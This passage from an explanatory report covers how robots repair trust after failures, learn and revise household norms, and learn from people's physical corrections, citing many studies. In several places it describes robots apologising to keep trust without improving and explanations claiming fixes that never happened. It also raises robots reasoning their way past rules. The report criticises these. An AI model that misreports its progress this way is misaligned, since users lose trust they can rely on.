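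The two experiments suggest that words can reduce the damage repeated failures do to some people's trust, but seldom undo it. The findings also create an incentive for manufacturers to make robots seem more capable of suffering, since this could make the robots' apologies more effective. Doing so would violate the congruence that Berzuk and colleagues want between a robot's appearance and its abilities. Esterwood and Robert discuss this concern about deception, and also warn that repairing trust in a robot that can't do a task any better will lead people to trust it when they shouldn't.

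*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), a proposal for detecting and repairing robot failures, reports earlier findings that trust drops more sharply when a robot breaks a promise than when it fails after a simpler repair. If Joan's robot promised to leave her glasses alone and broke that promise the next afternoon, it would risk losing more of her trust than if it had made a simpler repair.

### Refusals, fumbles and wrong objects

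A robot can lose trust even when it does the right thing. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game in which they needed a robot's help to put out some of the fires. Halfway through, the robot didn't come until 30 seconds after they called it, because it was helping someone out of the building. The players couldn't see this, and the robot told half of them only "I'm busy". It told the others that it had to help someone evacuate first.

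The explanation hardly reduced the initial loss of trust. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust fell from 8.11 to 4.26 after a curt refusal without an explanation and from 7.95 to 4.74 after a refusal with one. The robot then went back to helping both groups in exactly the same way. By the end of the game, trust had risen to 6.21 in the group without an explanation, regaining about half of the loss, and to 7.89 in the group with one, regaining nearly all of it.

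A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, produced a less clear result. Scores fell by 6.35 points without an explanation and by 5.79 with one. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the two drops are so similar that they are little evidence of a difference. The explanation may also have helped because "I'm busy" is rude.

Webb and colleagues suggest that teams may only need a "good enough" level of trust, which could also reduce overtrust. In this game, though, people suddenly lost trust because they misunderstood the robot's refusal. The robot had a good reason to refuse, and the explanation gave people the information they needed to judge it correctly.

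After a real failure, an apology tells people much less. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, studied 30 people who worked with a four-legged robot on two tasks inspired by construction work. It fetched foam bricks in one task and reported how many were left in the other. In each task it first succeeded and displayed a happy face, then failed, then displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. These are the average trust scores out of 100:

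| Task | After success | After failure | After apology | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering bricks | 76.5 | 57.0 | 65.6 | 44% |
| Reporting the number left | 74.2 | 54.1 | 61.8 | 38% |

The apology mainly made the robot seem nicer. In the delivery task, its warmth ratings returned to the high 70s, while its competence ratings rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Even that partial recovery is odd, because the robot had done nothing between the failure and the apology to show that it was more competent. Everyone received the apology, so the experiment also can't show how much trust would have returned if the robot had stayed silent while people calmed down.

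Trust also depends on the kind of failure, though the most harmful failures don't necessarily reduce it most. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed 326 people videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, people bet $2 of their own payment on either the robot or a coin toss and rated how confident they were in the bet. The researchers combined the bet and the rating into a score from -5 (very confident in the coin) to +5 (very confident in the robot).

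The score fell by 3.40 points after the robot fumbled and pushed the bottle around, and by 2.46 after it froze. It fell by 1.68 when the robot put a marker in a mug instead, and by 0.67 when it threw away a stapler. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos, the score rose by 0.19, and 42% of people thought the robot had succeeded. After correction for multiple tests, the overall difference between failures fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068), so the ranking is tentative.

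Even so, this ranking is worrying for a home. An owner can pick up a bottle that the robot has knocked about, but she may never get her thermos back. People seem to give a robot credit for moving smoothly, even when it moves the wrong thing. Joan's robot makes this kind of mistake when it lays her glasses neatly in the drawer without scratching them. A visitor who watched might conclude that the robot does its job very well.

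Each participant in Violette and colleagues' study then saw two successful attempts. The robot never apologised or explained anything, yet 95% of all participants eventually bet on it with at least moderate confidence. Those whose first video ended in failure remained a little less confident than those whose first video ended in success (3.88 versus 4.58). If the robot failed but then finished the job in the same video, the failure had no detectable effect on the next bet.

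### Repair by words and repair by changed behaviour

Mangalindan and colleagues' hospital experiment allows a rough comparison of words and successes within the same task. Their model treats trust as either high or low and estimates how likely it is to change after each event:

| Event | High trust stays high | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Successful delivery | 100% | 21% |
| Failure, short explanation | 83% | 0% |
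| Failure, long explanation | 74% | 10% |
| Failure, apology and promise | 67% | 4% |
| Failure, denial | 88% | 0% |

Denial was the best way to keep existing trust, because it shifted the blame. Mangalindan and colleagues advise against denial unless it is true. The long explanation was the best verbal way to win back lost trust, probably because it also described a remedy, such as a staff member cleaning the robot's camera. But an ordinary successful delivery was about twice as likely as the long explanation to win trust back.

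The percentages come from only 16 people. The robot always said something after a failure, so the messages can't be compared with silence. Each trial featured a robot with a different name, so an apology from one robot had to restore trust in the next.

Another flaw in the long explanations was that the robots said someone had fixed or was fixing the problem, but their success rate stayed at 75% throughout. A robot that generates its explanations with a large language model could easily do the same. Mazzola and colleagues warn that such explanations can be convincing without reflecting how the system reached its decision.

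Successes can only repair trust if people let the robot try again. In the hospital model, someone with low trust who drove the robot herself always stayed at low trust, because she never saw it succeed on its own. Similarly, Esterwood and Robert told the University of Michigan School of Information that people in workplaces may work around a robot that has learned from its mistake, so it may not get a chance to show what it has learned. Joan, for example, could start keeping her glasses in her cardigan pocket. If the robot then learned to leave glasses alone, she would have no way of finding out.

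After a real failure, a robot can therefore legitimately tell people that something has changed and that another try is worthwhile, as long as the change has already happened. Esterwood advises that robots should master a task before trying to repair someone's trust, or they risk losing it for good. The tidying robot could leave Joan's glasses alone for a week, then tell her that it has stopped moving them. She could check by leaving an old pair on the arm of her chair.

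Under Guo and Yang's model, a robot might keep a user's trust by apologising without ever changing, if apologies reduce the damage from each failure. Suppose the robot succeeds nine times in ten, so that trust settles at 0.75. If an apology always halves the damage, from 3 to 1.5, trust settles at 0.86 instead. Trust also settles at 0.86 if the robot doesn't apologise but halves its failure rate. A trust questionnaire would show the same improvement in both cases, even though the apologising robot fails as often as before.

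If a failure happens every time, an apology only delays the loss of trust, because trust falls to zero when reliability is zero, however little damage each failure does. The calculation also assumes that the hundredth apology works as well as the first, which the "three strikes" result gives some reason to doubt. An apology without a lasting change can therefore sustain trust mainly when failures are rare, or when people respond more to the robot's manner than to what it does. In the second case, people may keep accepting the robot's behaviour even though the apologies have given them no better reason to.

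### What happens after the first session

None of these experiments followed people for long enough to see whether Joan would tire of the apologies:

| Experiment | People | Failures or refusals each person saw | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esterwood and Robert, warehouse | 400 | 3, or none in one group | 15 to 25 minutes |
| Webb and colleagues | 38 | 1 | About 20 minutes |
| Mangalindan and colleagues | 16 | About a quarter of the deliveries they left to the robot | About an hour |
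| Naderi and colleagues | 30 | 2 | 90 to 120 minutes |
| Violette and colleagues | 326 | 1, or none in one group | Three short videos |

New studies often still expose each participant to only one error. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026), in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, plan an online experiment on whether jokes make a robot's apologies more effective. They expect humour to help after a minor error and to help less, or even backfire, after a serious one. Because each participant will experience one error, the study won't show how people respond when a robot repeats the same joke after later errors.

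A day or a week between failures could change the results in either direction. Joan might forget a single mistake overnight, or she might spend the evening telling Petra about it. By the third week she would also know whether the robot's apologies were followed by any change, which she couldn't learn in a twenty-minute session. As in the Karotz study, dropout could make the results look better than they are.

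A better test would give three groups of households the same robot for a few months, with the same faults at the start. In one group the robot would apologise but keep making the mistakes, in another it would stop making them without comment, and in the third it would stop and tell people it had. The researchers would need to record whether people still leave their glasses within its reach, as well as how much they say they trust it.

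## How robots learn social norms and revise them

To regain Joan's trust, the tidying robot first has to learn that people expect it to leave her glasses alone. Households have many such rules, mostly unwritten, and the rules change.

One example is the rule "do not enter the bedroom". Joan's bedroom connects the hall to the bathroom, but in January nobody goes in once she is in bed, so Petra and Sam take a longer route to the bathroom. In April, after a fall, Joan needs help at night, and Wim starts coming at eleven and again at four. He needs both hands to lift her, so he wants the robot to bring towels to the bed. The robot now needs an exception to the rule for when Wim is lifting Joan, but the rule still holds the rest of the time.

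### The parts of a norm

Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, make the idea of a shared expectation precise enough for a robot to store. An instruction counts as a norm only if enough people in a community demand it of one another and actually follow it. They write a norm as N = ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩. In January, the bedroom rule might look like this:

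| Part | Meaning | Bedroom rule |
|---|---|---|
| S | Community | The household and Wim |
| C | Context | Joan's bedroom, after she has gone to bed |
| A | Action | Entering |
| D_f | Force, from -1 (forbidden) through 0 (permitted) to +1 (required) | -0.9 |
| P | How far people follow it | 0.95 |

Force distinguishes a norm from a preference. The robot can also store force and prevalence as ranges when it is unsure of them.

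In this scheme, a robot plans by minimising the total penalty for breaking norms, each weighted by its force. It gets no reward for obeying them, because it could then collect endless reward for all the prohibitions it isn't breaking. Efficiency is another norm, perhaps with a force of +0.3. If the robot has to take a towel to the bathroom at night, cutting through the bedroom would carry a penalty of 0.9 and going round carries one of 0.3, so it goes round.

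Suppose that in April the robot also has a norm of bringing carers what they ask for, with a force of +0.6. When Wim calls for towels, the prohibition on entering outweighs this norm (0.9 against 0.6), so the robot stops at the door. The household could raise the force of Wim's requests to +1, but the robot would then also come in to bring him his phone charger. A better revision is to keep the general prohibition and add a narrower context, in which Wim is with Joan and calls for something she needs. Malle and colleagues give a similar example of a hospital robot that has to be quiet in a patient's room but should answer if the patient asks a question.

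People's knowledge of norms also depends on context. Malle and colleagues showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library and a beach, and asked what people are either supposed to do or not allowed to do there. They listed the ten most common answers to each question for each of eight places. Of the 80 required actions, 70 appeared for only one place, compared with 37 of the 80 forbidden ones. In a second study, people recognised prohibitions more slowly and less reliably than requirements. People teaching a robot are therefore less likely to mention a prohibition such as the bedroom rule.

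### Teaching by question and answer

Malle and colleagues propose to start with norms collected from people and documents, then refine them in a *Norm Learning Game*. The robot proposes a plan in text or virtual reality, and people from the community tell it if it has mistaken the context, missed a norm or given one the wrong force. Because the robot only proposes its plans, it can learn about prohibitions, such as one against taking a shortcut through Joan's bedroom, without breaking them. It can also point out contradictions in people's answers. The design had not yet been fully tested.

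Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried a simpler form of teaching on Pepper, a wheeled humanoid robot. They drove it to ten places on a university campus, two each of five types, such as libraries and kitchens. At each place, Pepper guessed the type from its camera video and asked up to three questions about whether actions such as talking quietly were permitted. An experimenter typed the answers. Pepper recognised four of the five places of a new type as new, and correctly identified four of the five places of a familiar type. A robot with a similar error rate in a house would often apply one room's rules in another.

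Pepper stored each permission with an uncertainty interval [α, β], where α measures how strongly the evidence supports the permission and β measures how plausible the permission remains given that evidence. An interval of [0, 1] would mean that the robot has no evidence either way. A single "no" set the interval to [0, 0] and a single "yes" set it to [1, 1], so one answer removed all uncertainty.

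At the first library, the experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted. At the second, the experimenter said it was permitted, and the interval changed from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5]. The interval for talking quietly in kitchens ended at [0.5, 1], presumably because the "yes" came first there. If so, the result depends on the order of the two answers, and the older answer counts for more.

That would be a poor way to revise the bedroom rule. Joan's "no" in January would give [0, 0], and Wim's "yes" in April would only move it to [0, 0.5]. The interval also doesn't show whether the rule has changed, Joan and Wim disagree, or they had different situations in mind. Both answers about the libraries could have been correct, as could both about the bedroom. Ayub and Wagner did not have the robot act on what it had learned, leaving that for later work.

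### Attaching norms to roles

If the robot has learned that "Wim may call me in", it has to learn the rule again for whoever replaces Wim when he is ill. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) avoids this by storing norms in an *institution*, a reusable set of roles, actions, objects and the norms that connect them. A separate *grounding* assigns actual people and robots to the roles, behaviours to the actions, and things to the objects.

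For night care, the roles might be carer, resident and helper. Two norms would be that the helper must bring the towels and that the carer calls before the helper enters. The grounding makes Wim the carer and the robot the helper. When a replacement comes, the household changes one line of the grounding and leaves the norms as they are.

Tomic and colleagues demonstrated this with a chasing game in which a runner visits letters on the floor and says a word beginning with each. They first had two robots play it, then replaced the robot runner with a child by changing only the role assignments. Their software can check in advance whether the players can do what the norms require. It can also check whether a recorded sequence of events obeyed those norms. The household could use a check like this to find out whether the robot went in before Wim called.

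People have to write these norms by hand, so the framework helps a robot reuse norms but not discover them. It also gives each agent only one role at a time, so when Petra fills in for Wim, someone has to change her role and then change it back. Tomic and colleagues also leave open how a robot should combine institutions that apply at the same time, such as a game and the school where children play it. Night care raises the same problem because it takes place in a home with its own rules.

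### Inferring a norm from what people do

A robot might learn the bedroom rule without being told, by noticing that Petra and Sam keep taking the longer way to the bathroom. Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built simulated agents that learn this way. Each agent starts with a list of possible norms and a probability for each. It assumes that everyone else knows the norms and mostly follows them while pursuing their own goals. After each action it sees, it updates every norm separately:

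new odds = old odds × (chance of the action if the norm holds ÷ chance if it doesn't)

The agents calculate these chances by planning what someone would do with and without the norm. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would take the long way 95% of the time if the bedroom rule held and 50% of the time if it didn't. Each detour then multiplies the odds that the rule holds by 1.9. If the robot starts with a probability of 5%, it reaches 97% after ten detours, which is above the 95% at which Oldenburg and Tan count a norm as learned.

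Then Wim goes in at night. Entering has a chance of 5% under the rule and 50% without it, so each visit divides the odds that the rule holds by ten. The first visit lowers the rule's probability from 97% to 76%, and the second lowers it to 24%. After a single night, the robot concludes that anyone may enter. But if it had seen a hundred detours before April, Wim would have to go in 26 times before the probability fell below 95%. With the same method, the robot can therefore drop a norm too quickly or too slowly, depending on how long it has been watching.

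The robot does better if its list also includes "nobody except a carer may enter". The detours also support this rule, and Wim's visits don't count against it, so the robot gives up the general rule and keeps the narrower one. Oldenburg and Tan's agents could learn rules that depended on roles, but someone still has to put the right kind of exception on the list in advance.

In the main learning test, one newcomer joined three experienced agents who picked apples and kept a river clean. The experienced agents followed five of 68 possible norms. The newcomer learned about four of the five within 300 steps, whereas methods that learn only by trial and error need millions. But it also learned roughly nine norms that didn't exist, so on average only 32% of the norms it learned were real. Some of the false norms overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidences. For example, the newcomer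 inferred that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% polluted, because regular cleaning kept the river from ever getting that polluted.

Prohibitions spread easily in these simulations, even when agents lived for only 50 steps before novices replaced them. Obligations did not survive reliably when agents lived for 600 steps, partly because agents had few chances to see them carried out. People may therefore need to tell a robot its obligations, but it can learn some prohibitions by watching people if it knows which route they would otherwise have taken.

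### How well language models learn unfamiliar norms

A robot controlled by a large language model starts with many common norms, but not those peculiar to one household. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models can learn norms they couldn't have known beforehand. The model plays a newcomer to a café, represented as a grid, where several simulated people follow one hidden norm. The newcomer does errands, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Anyone who breaks the norm is marked with a red X visible to everyone. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, twice what it earns for reaching a goal.

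The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary. They restrict where people may go, how or when they may move, how they queue, and how they share seats and doors. One of them forbids entering a marked zone, much like the bedroom rule. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm and records its current belief about it along the way. It then has to use its final belief to complete new errands where the shortest route breaks the norm. An attempt is a joint success only if the newcomer reaches both goals without a violation.

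| Newcomer | Joint success, same layout | Joint success, new layout | Goals reached, same layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% | 86.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% | 90.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.3% | 4.0% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% | 99.7% |
| Best human result per norm | 88.0% | 88.0% | 100% |

Ministral was the best of four smaller open models. The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it isn't an average, because Li and colleagues kept only the best result for each norm. Fifty people tried two norms each, drawn from 25 of the 50 norms. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without the norm is more informative, because it shows that most of the difficulty lies in discovering the norm rather than obeying it.

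The stronger models' beliefs improved quickly during the first 50 steps and then largely stopped improving, although the models kept breaking the norms and seeing sanctions. They learned most from their own violations, less from other people's, and almost nothing from watching people comply. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, either alone or in combination with their own mistakes. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it must not move within six squares of anyone from another social group. It saw others do this 173 times without being sanctioned, but revised its belief only after it was sanctioned for one of its own moves.

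Some of this imbalance may come from the test itself. The models' memory held only the last ten steps and up to five earlier ones that had led to a sanction, which left out long stretches of ordinary behaviour. The instructions also stated in words when the newcomer itself had been sanctioned. Li and colleagues trained a small model on related tasks, which raised its joint success on new norms from zero to at most 13.7% but hardly changed how much it learned from others.

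NormGym doesn't test revision, because its norms never changed during a run, but its results suggest where revision could fail. A robot that obeys an outdated prohibition can't learn from its own actions that the prohibited behaviour has become acceptable. It has to notice other people doing it without objection, which is the evidence these models used least. Learning from violations is also a problem, since the robot would have to enter Joan's bedroom to find out that it shouldn't. Even then, there is no red X at home, and Joan had stopped complaining by week 8.

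### The letter and the spirit of a rule

Malle and colleagues cite Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, who argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is too limited to learn moral norms without explicit representations of what is required or forbidden. People can also read and change an explicit rule, but none of the five parts of a norm records the rule's purpose.

Joan may want the robot to stay out of her bedroom because it wakes her, or because its camera might film her undressed. If the robot parks in the doorway with its camera pointing at the bed, it follows the rule as stated but defeats the purpose of protecting her privacy. If she falls at two in the morning and calls for help, following the rule could lead to her death. Malle and colleagues expect a competent robot to break a moderate prohibition when a much stronger requirement conflicts with it. That principle covers the fall but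 not the doorway, where the robot breaks no stated norm.

Knowing the rule's purpose would also help with the towels. If Joan is worried about the camera, the robot could come in with the lens covered. If she is worried about her sleep, the rule hardly matters while Wim is lifting her.

A robot allowed to reason about the purposes of rules could find a reason to break any rule. It might decide, for example, that Joan sleeps too deeply to notice. It would be safer to let the robot use a rule's purpose to be more careful than the rule requires, but make it ask before doing anything the rule forbids, except in an emergency. Some rules, including NormGym's norms by design, have no purpose that the robot could work out. It should still follow them, for example by leaving a late grandfather's chair alone when the family insists that nobody sits in it.

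### What an average hides

Suppose the household now disagrees about the bedroom. Four people rate two ways of delivering the towels from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Everyone gives waiting at the door a 3. Petra, Sam and Wim give entering a 5, but Joan, who is in the bed, gives it a 1. Entering averages 4 and waiting averages 3, so a robot that follows the average goes in. The average doesn't show that anyone objected, or that the objection came from the person in the bed.

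Ozbey, Doğan and colleagues (2026), in *StARS*, predict each person's rating instead. Their method comes from recommender systems, which use people's past ratings to guess what else they would like. In simplified notation, the prediction for one action is

rating = (p × (q + h) + h) × r + offsets

Here p describes the person, h describes visible features of the scene such as its layout, q describes what the system learns about the scene from other ratings, and r describes the action. The offsets adjust for people who rate everything harshly and scenes that everyone rates low. In the real system p, q, h and r are lists of numbers, but single numbers show the idea. Suppose q and h are both 0.5, r is -1 for entering, and the offsets add up to 3.5. A person with p = 2 then gets a predicted rating of 1, and a person with p = 0 gets 3. The second h doesn't depend on the person, so the system can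 use it to predict her rating even when it knows little about her.

Ozbey and colleagues tested the method on two sets of ratings of robot behaviour. In one, 444 people judged tasks such as vacuuming or carrying drinks in simulated living rooms, with about 21 ratings per person and only three per scene. In the other, 12 people rated how robots move around people. The researchers report that modelling individual raters consistently improved predictions on both sets, even with few ratings per person.

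These people only judged scenes, so their ratings don't show what they would accept after living with the robot for three months. Ozbey and colleagues also describe their system as following each user's norms, but by Malle and colleagues' definition a norm belongs to a community, and one person's rating may express only a preference. With better predictions, the robot would know that Joan objects, but to settle the conflict it would also have to decide whether her objection outweighs Wim's need for towels.

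### Seven troubles with following norms

Designers often treat norm-following as a way to make robots behave well. Philosophical critics reply that people follow many norms that are harmful, unpopular or simply habitual, and they list seven troubles that a norm-compliant robot can run into:

| Trouble | How it arises | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| Norm bias | Designers build in the norms of their own group | The robot asks a veiled guest to uncover her face |
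| Paternalism | Someone decides which norms are good for others | It ignores any order that contains a swear word |
| Tyranny of the majority | A vote or average overrules the minority | It enters because three out of four approve |
| Pluralistic ignorance | People follow a norm they dislike because they think others support it | It serves lunch at noon, though everyone would privately prefer two |
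| Paths of least resistance | People keep up a habit they have agreed to drop | It brings Sam's plate to Petra, though Sam is supposed to wash it |
| Outdated norms | The community moves on and the robot doesn't | It stops at the bedroom door when Wim calls |
| Norm change caused by technology | People adopt new norms to suit the machine | Joan's door stays open all night because the robot can't turn the handle |

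The case for following norms is still strong. Norms make behaviour predictable, and they guide a robot when it can't foresee the consequences of an action. They also protect things that nobody put into its objective. For example, the six o'clock count doesn't include Joan's privacy, but the bedroom rule protects it without anyone having to measure it. In Oldenburg and Tan's simulation, agents collected more apples in total and kept more of their orchards alive when the experienced ones followed all five norms than when they followed none. The researchers had chosen useful norms, though, and some of the others they tried helped much less. The critics would keep norm-following, but they want robots to continue updating their norms and designers to ask people whether they really endorse a norm or only think that others do.

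Outdated norms are hard to detect because the first sign of change looks like a violation. When the Covid-19 pandemic began, Europeans largely stopped shaking hands within weeks. A robot watching the first person refuse a handshake couldn't have known whether she was being rude or adopting a new norm. This problem is easier to handle in a home than in a whole society, because the people who change the rule can tell the robot, and the robot can also ask. If it sees Wim go in at eleven, asking Joan about it in the morning would settle the question, while a hundred detours and 26 visits might not. Changes that nobody announces, such as Sam gradually losing interest in his railway, are harder to handle.

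A robot that still follows an outdated norm can also lead people to follow it. A replacement carer who sees the robot waiting outside the bedroom may conclude that Joan doesn't want helpers to come in at night. If the carer then waits outside too, the robot counts her behaviour as further evidence for the rule.

The evidence that robots create new norms is weaker. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of the people who used voice assistants said they were rude to the assistants, and some researchers have reported that regular users also give other people more orders. Rudeness to a voice assistant doesn't show that people become ruder to each other, and findings about voice assistants may not apply to robots that share a home. Oldenburg and Tan's simulations show how new norms could start. When three agents began with no norms and learned from one another, they settled on shared norms, many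 of which were useless. Those agents had a built-in motive to comply, which people don't have to the same degree.

A robot's questions could have a similar effect. If Sam orders a robot to hide Joan's walking stick and the robot asks which stick he means, it implies that hiding a stick is fine. The robot would do better to check whether an order is acceptable before asking for details.

The open door is probably the more typical case, because it begins as a convenience and nobody decides to make it a rule. Petra props the door open one night in April so the robot can get through with the towels. By June everyone leaves it open, and a robot that learns by watching would record that the household expects this. It would be wrong to treat the habit as Joan's wish, since nobody has asked her whether she wants to sleep with the door open.

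## How a correction becomes changed behaviour

Joan could end the habit of leaving her door open by telling the robot she wants it shut, if telling the robot changes what it does. A simpler case shows how much that involves. Petra works at the kitchen table, and in April the robot starts bringing her tea. It moves the cup along the shortest path to the free spot by her elbow, which passes over her open laptop. She pushes the robot's arm aside.

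For the push to make a lasting difference, Petra first has to notice the fault, which she may miss if she is busy typing. She also has to intervene in time, which Joan often couldn't do because of her poor sight. The robot then has to infer what the push meant, which could be to keep away from the laptop, keep away from Petra, carry cups lower or slow down. It has to update whatever determines its path without changing anything else. Finally, it has to apply the update next time, when the laptop may be on the sofa, and still apply it in June, after it has learned forty other things.

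If the robot misunderstands Petra's push, changes the wrong thing or forgets the correction, the cup passes over her laptop again, and she can't tell which of these happened. Joan can't tell why her glasses are back in the drawer either, although the robot's apology shows that it registered her complaint.

### When people step in

Methods that learn from corrections usually assume that people can tell when a robot is about to make a mistake, and step in only then. If so, the robot can treat the lack of a correction as approval. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) tested these assumptions with 60 people. Each participant watched a robot arm make 64 attempts to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and could grab the arm and guide it at any time.

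For half of the participants, the arm was competent and headed for the right hole in 75% of attempts, while for the others it did so in only 25%. The arm also had three types of motion. *Predictable* motion followed a short, efficient path. *Legible* motion exaggerated the arm's direction so that an onlooker could tell early which hole it was heading for. *Illegible* motion first took the arm toward holes it wasn't going to use. Ten people saw each combination of competence and motion.

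| What the researchers expected | What they found |
|---|---|
| People correct a robot earlier if its motion is legible | No evidence either way |
| People correct a competent robot later | The reverse, if its motion was legible or predictable |
| People miss more failures by a competent robot | The reverse: they missed 2.8% of its failures and 11.3% of the incompetent robot's |
| People make more unnecessary corrections to an incompetent robot | The reverse: they corrected 2.0% of its good attempts and 9.8% of the competent robot's |
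| Legible motion helps people judge whether a correction is needed | No evidence either way |
| More precise corrections take more physical effort | Supported, though the link was weak |

With legible motion, people stopped the competent arm when an average of 16% of its path remained, and the incompetent arm when only 4% remained. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more from a competent robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give an incompetent one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness could also explain the missed failures, since the incompetent arm needed three times as many corrections. But people missed more failures in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness.

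These results make silence a poor sign of approval when a robot is bad at its job. The incompetent arm was going to fail in 48 of its 64 attempts, so a miss rate of 11.3% means that each person let about five failures pass, along with about sixteen successes. About one in four of the attempts that people left uncorrected was therefore a failure. The same calculation for the competent arm gives about one in a hundred. (Wang and colleagues also report this measure directly, at 4% for the incompetent arm and 7% for the competent one, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures.)

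The tidying robot puts away 58 of 60 objects, so the study would suggest that people are quick to correct it, but Joan gave up correcting it. Her response may have differed because Wang and colleagues falsely told participants that the arm was learning from them, and the arm followed their hands at once whenever they moved it. No participant had to decide whether to correct a robot after weeks of corrections that had achieved nothing.

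### Four ways to correct a robot

A push is usually a *partial correction*, in which the person shifts the robot's action but part of that action remains. In a *takeover*, she replaces the robot's action with her own, for example by driving it to the table by remote control. She can also give the robot a spoken instruction or write it an explicit rule. These channels differ in what they convey and in what they cost her:

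| Channel | What it conveys | What it leaves open | Cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | A path that she would prefer to this one | Which aspect of the path was wrong | Being within reach at the right moment |
| Takeover | A full example of acceptable behaviour | Why it is better, and whether the robot would have failed | Attention until the task is finished |
| Spoken instruction | What matters, and often why | How much it matters, and which cases it covers | One sentence, if the robot understands it |
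| Explicit rule | What to do in a stated context | Cases that she didn't foresee | Thinking ahead, and often using an app |

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) argues that demonstrations show a robot how to behave but not why. "Don't spill tea on my laptop" names both the object and the damage Petra wants to avoid. But it doesn't specify how many centimetres the robot should detour if a longer route lets the tea cool, which her push at least suggests.

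Petra would naturally push the arm and speak at the same time, but combining kinds of feedback makes learning harder. According to *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), a robot that learns from several kinds of feedback has needed either advance information about the tasks a person might have in mind or reinforcement learning to find the best path. In a home, the manufacturer would have to anticipate what the family wants, or the robot would have to practise.

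Another way to reduce the burden of correction is to replace human feedback with criticism from a model. *The Robot's Inner Critic* (Lim, Yoon and Park, 2026) notes that human feedback is slow and expensive to collect, and that asking for it during an interaction can make people less satisfied. In the paper's system, a robot tries out a gesture in simulation, a model trained on images and text criticises it, and the system revises the faulty step. In a user study with five types of robot and 20 scenarios, people preferred the resulting behaviour to that of earlier methods. Such a critic could spare a family from correcting a clumsy wave, but it has no information about Joan's habit of reading every afternoon.

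### From a push to new weights

Most robot arms that work near people treat a push as a disturbance. Under the usual method, *impedance control*, the arm behaves as if a spring connected it to its planned path. It gives way when Petra pushes and returns to the path when she lets go, so she would have to hold it away from the laptop until the cup was on the table.

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues, 2017) proposes that the robot treat a person's push as evidence about what the person wants. The robot describes each possible path by its *features*, measurable properties such as its length or its distance from a laptop. Each feature has a weight, and the robot chooses the path with the highest weighted total.

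When someone pushes the arm, the robot estimates the path she has in mind. It bends its planned path in the direction of the push, moving nearby points along with the one she touched, as if the path were elastic. The ends stay where they are. The robot then compares the two paths and updates its weights:

new weights = old weights + step size × (features of the corrected path - features of the robot's path)

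The rule follows from the assumption that the corrected path scores higher than the robot's path under the person's true weights. Weights that widen this gap are therefore more plausible. Considering the gap alone would favour ever larger weights, so Bajcsy and colleagues subtract a penalty for moving away from the robot's initial weights. The penalty is the squared distance moved, divided by twice the step size. The formula gives exactly the weights that best balance the gap against the penalty. A large step size therefore means placing little confidence in the initial weights.

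Suppose the features are speed and distance from the laptop, and the robot starts with weights of 1.0 and 0.2. Its own path scores 0.9 for speed and 0.2 for distance, while Petra's corrected path scores 0.7 and 0.6. With a step size of 0.5, the update is:

- Speed: 1.0 + 0.5 × (0.7 - 0.9) = 0.9
- Distance from the laptop: 0.2 + 0.5 × (0.6 - 0.2) = 0.4

The robot now cares twice as much about the laptop. It also values speed less, although Petra never asked for that.

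This one update isn't enough to make the robot choose Petra's path. Under the new weights, its original path scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.89, and hers scores 0.87. If the same update happens again, the weights become 0.8 and 0.6, and her path scores higher, 0.92 to 0.84. (A real robot can also choose paths in between, so it might move part of the way after the first update.) The robot updates its weights at every moment of contact, so holding its arm for longer changes them more. Petra probably doesn't know this, so after a quick tap she might think the robot had ignored her.

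Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a robot arm that carried a cup. Participants had to make the arm hold the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or keep it away from a laptop. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less time in contact than a robot with ordinary impedance control, and it stayed closer to the desired behaviour. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, compared with 1.70 for the impedance-controlled robot, but they didn't find it significantly more predictable. One participant said that a hard enough push sometimes made it "fall into another mode".

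The other robot couldn't learn, so the comparison shows that learning from pushes helps, but not that it is the best method. All ten participants had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which behaviour to aim for. The method was designed to change how the robot does the rest of the current task. Bajcsy and colleagues leave open how and when the robot should apply what it has learned to new tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether the robot would keep tomorrow's tea away from the laptop.

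### When a push teaches too much

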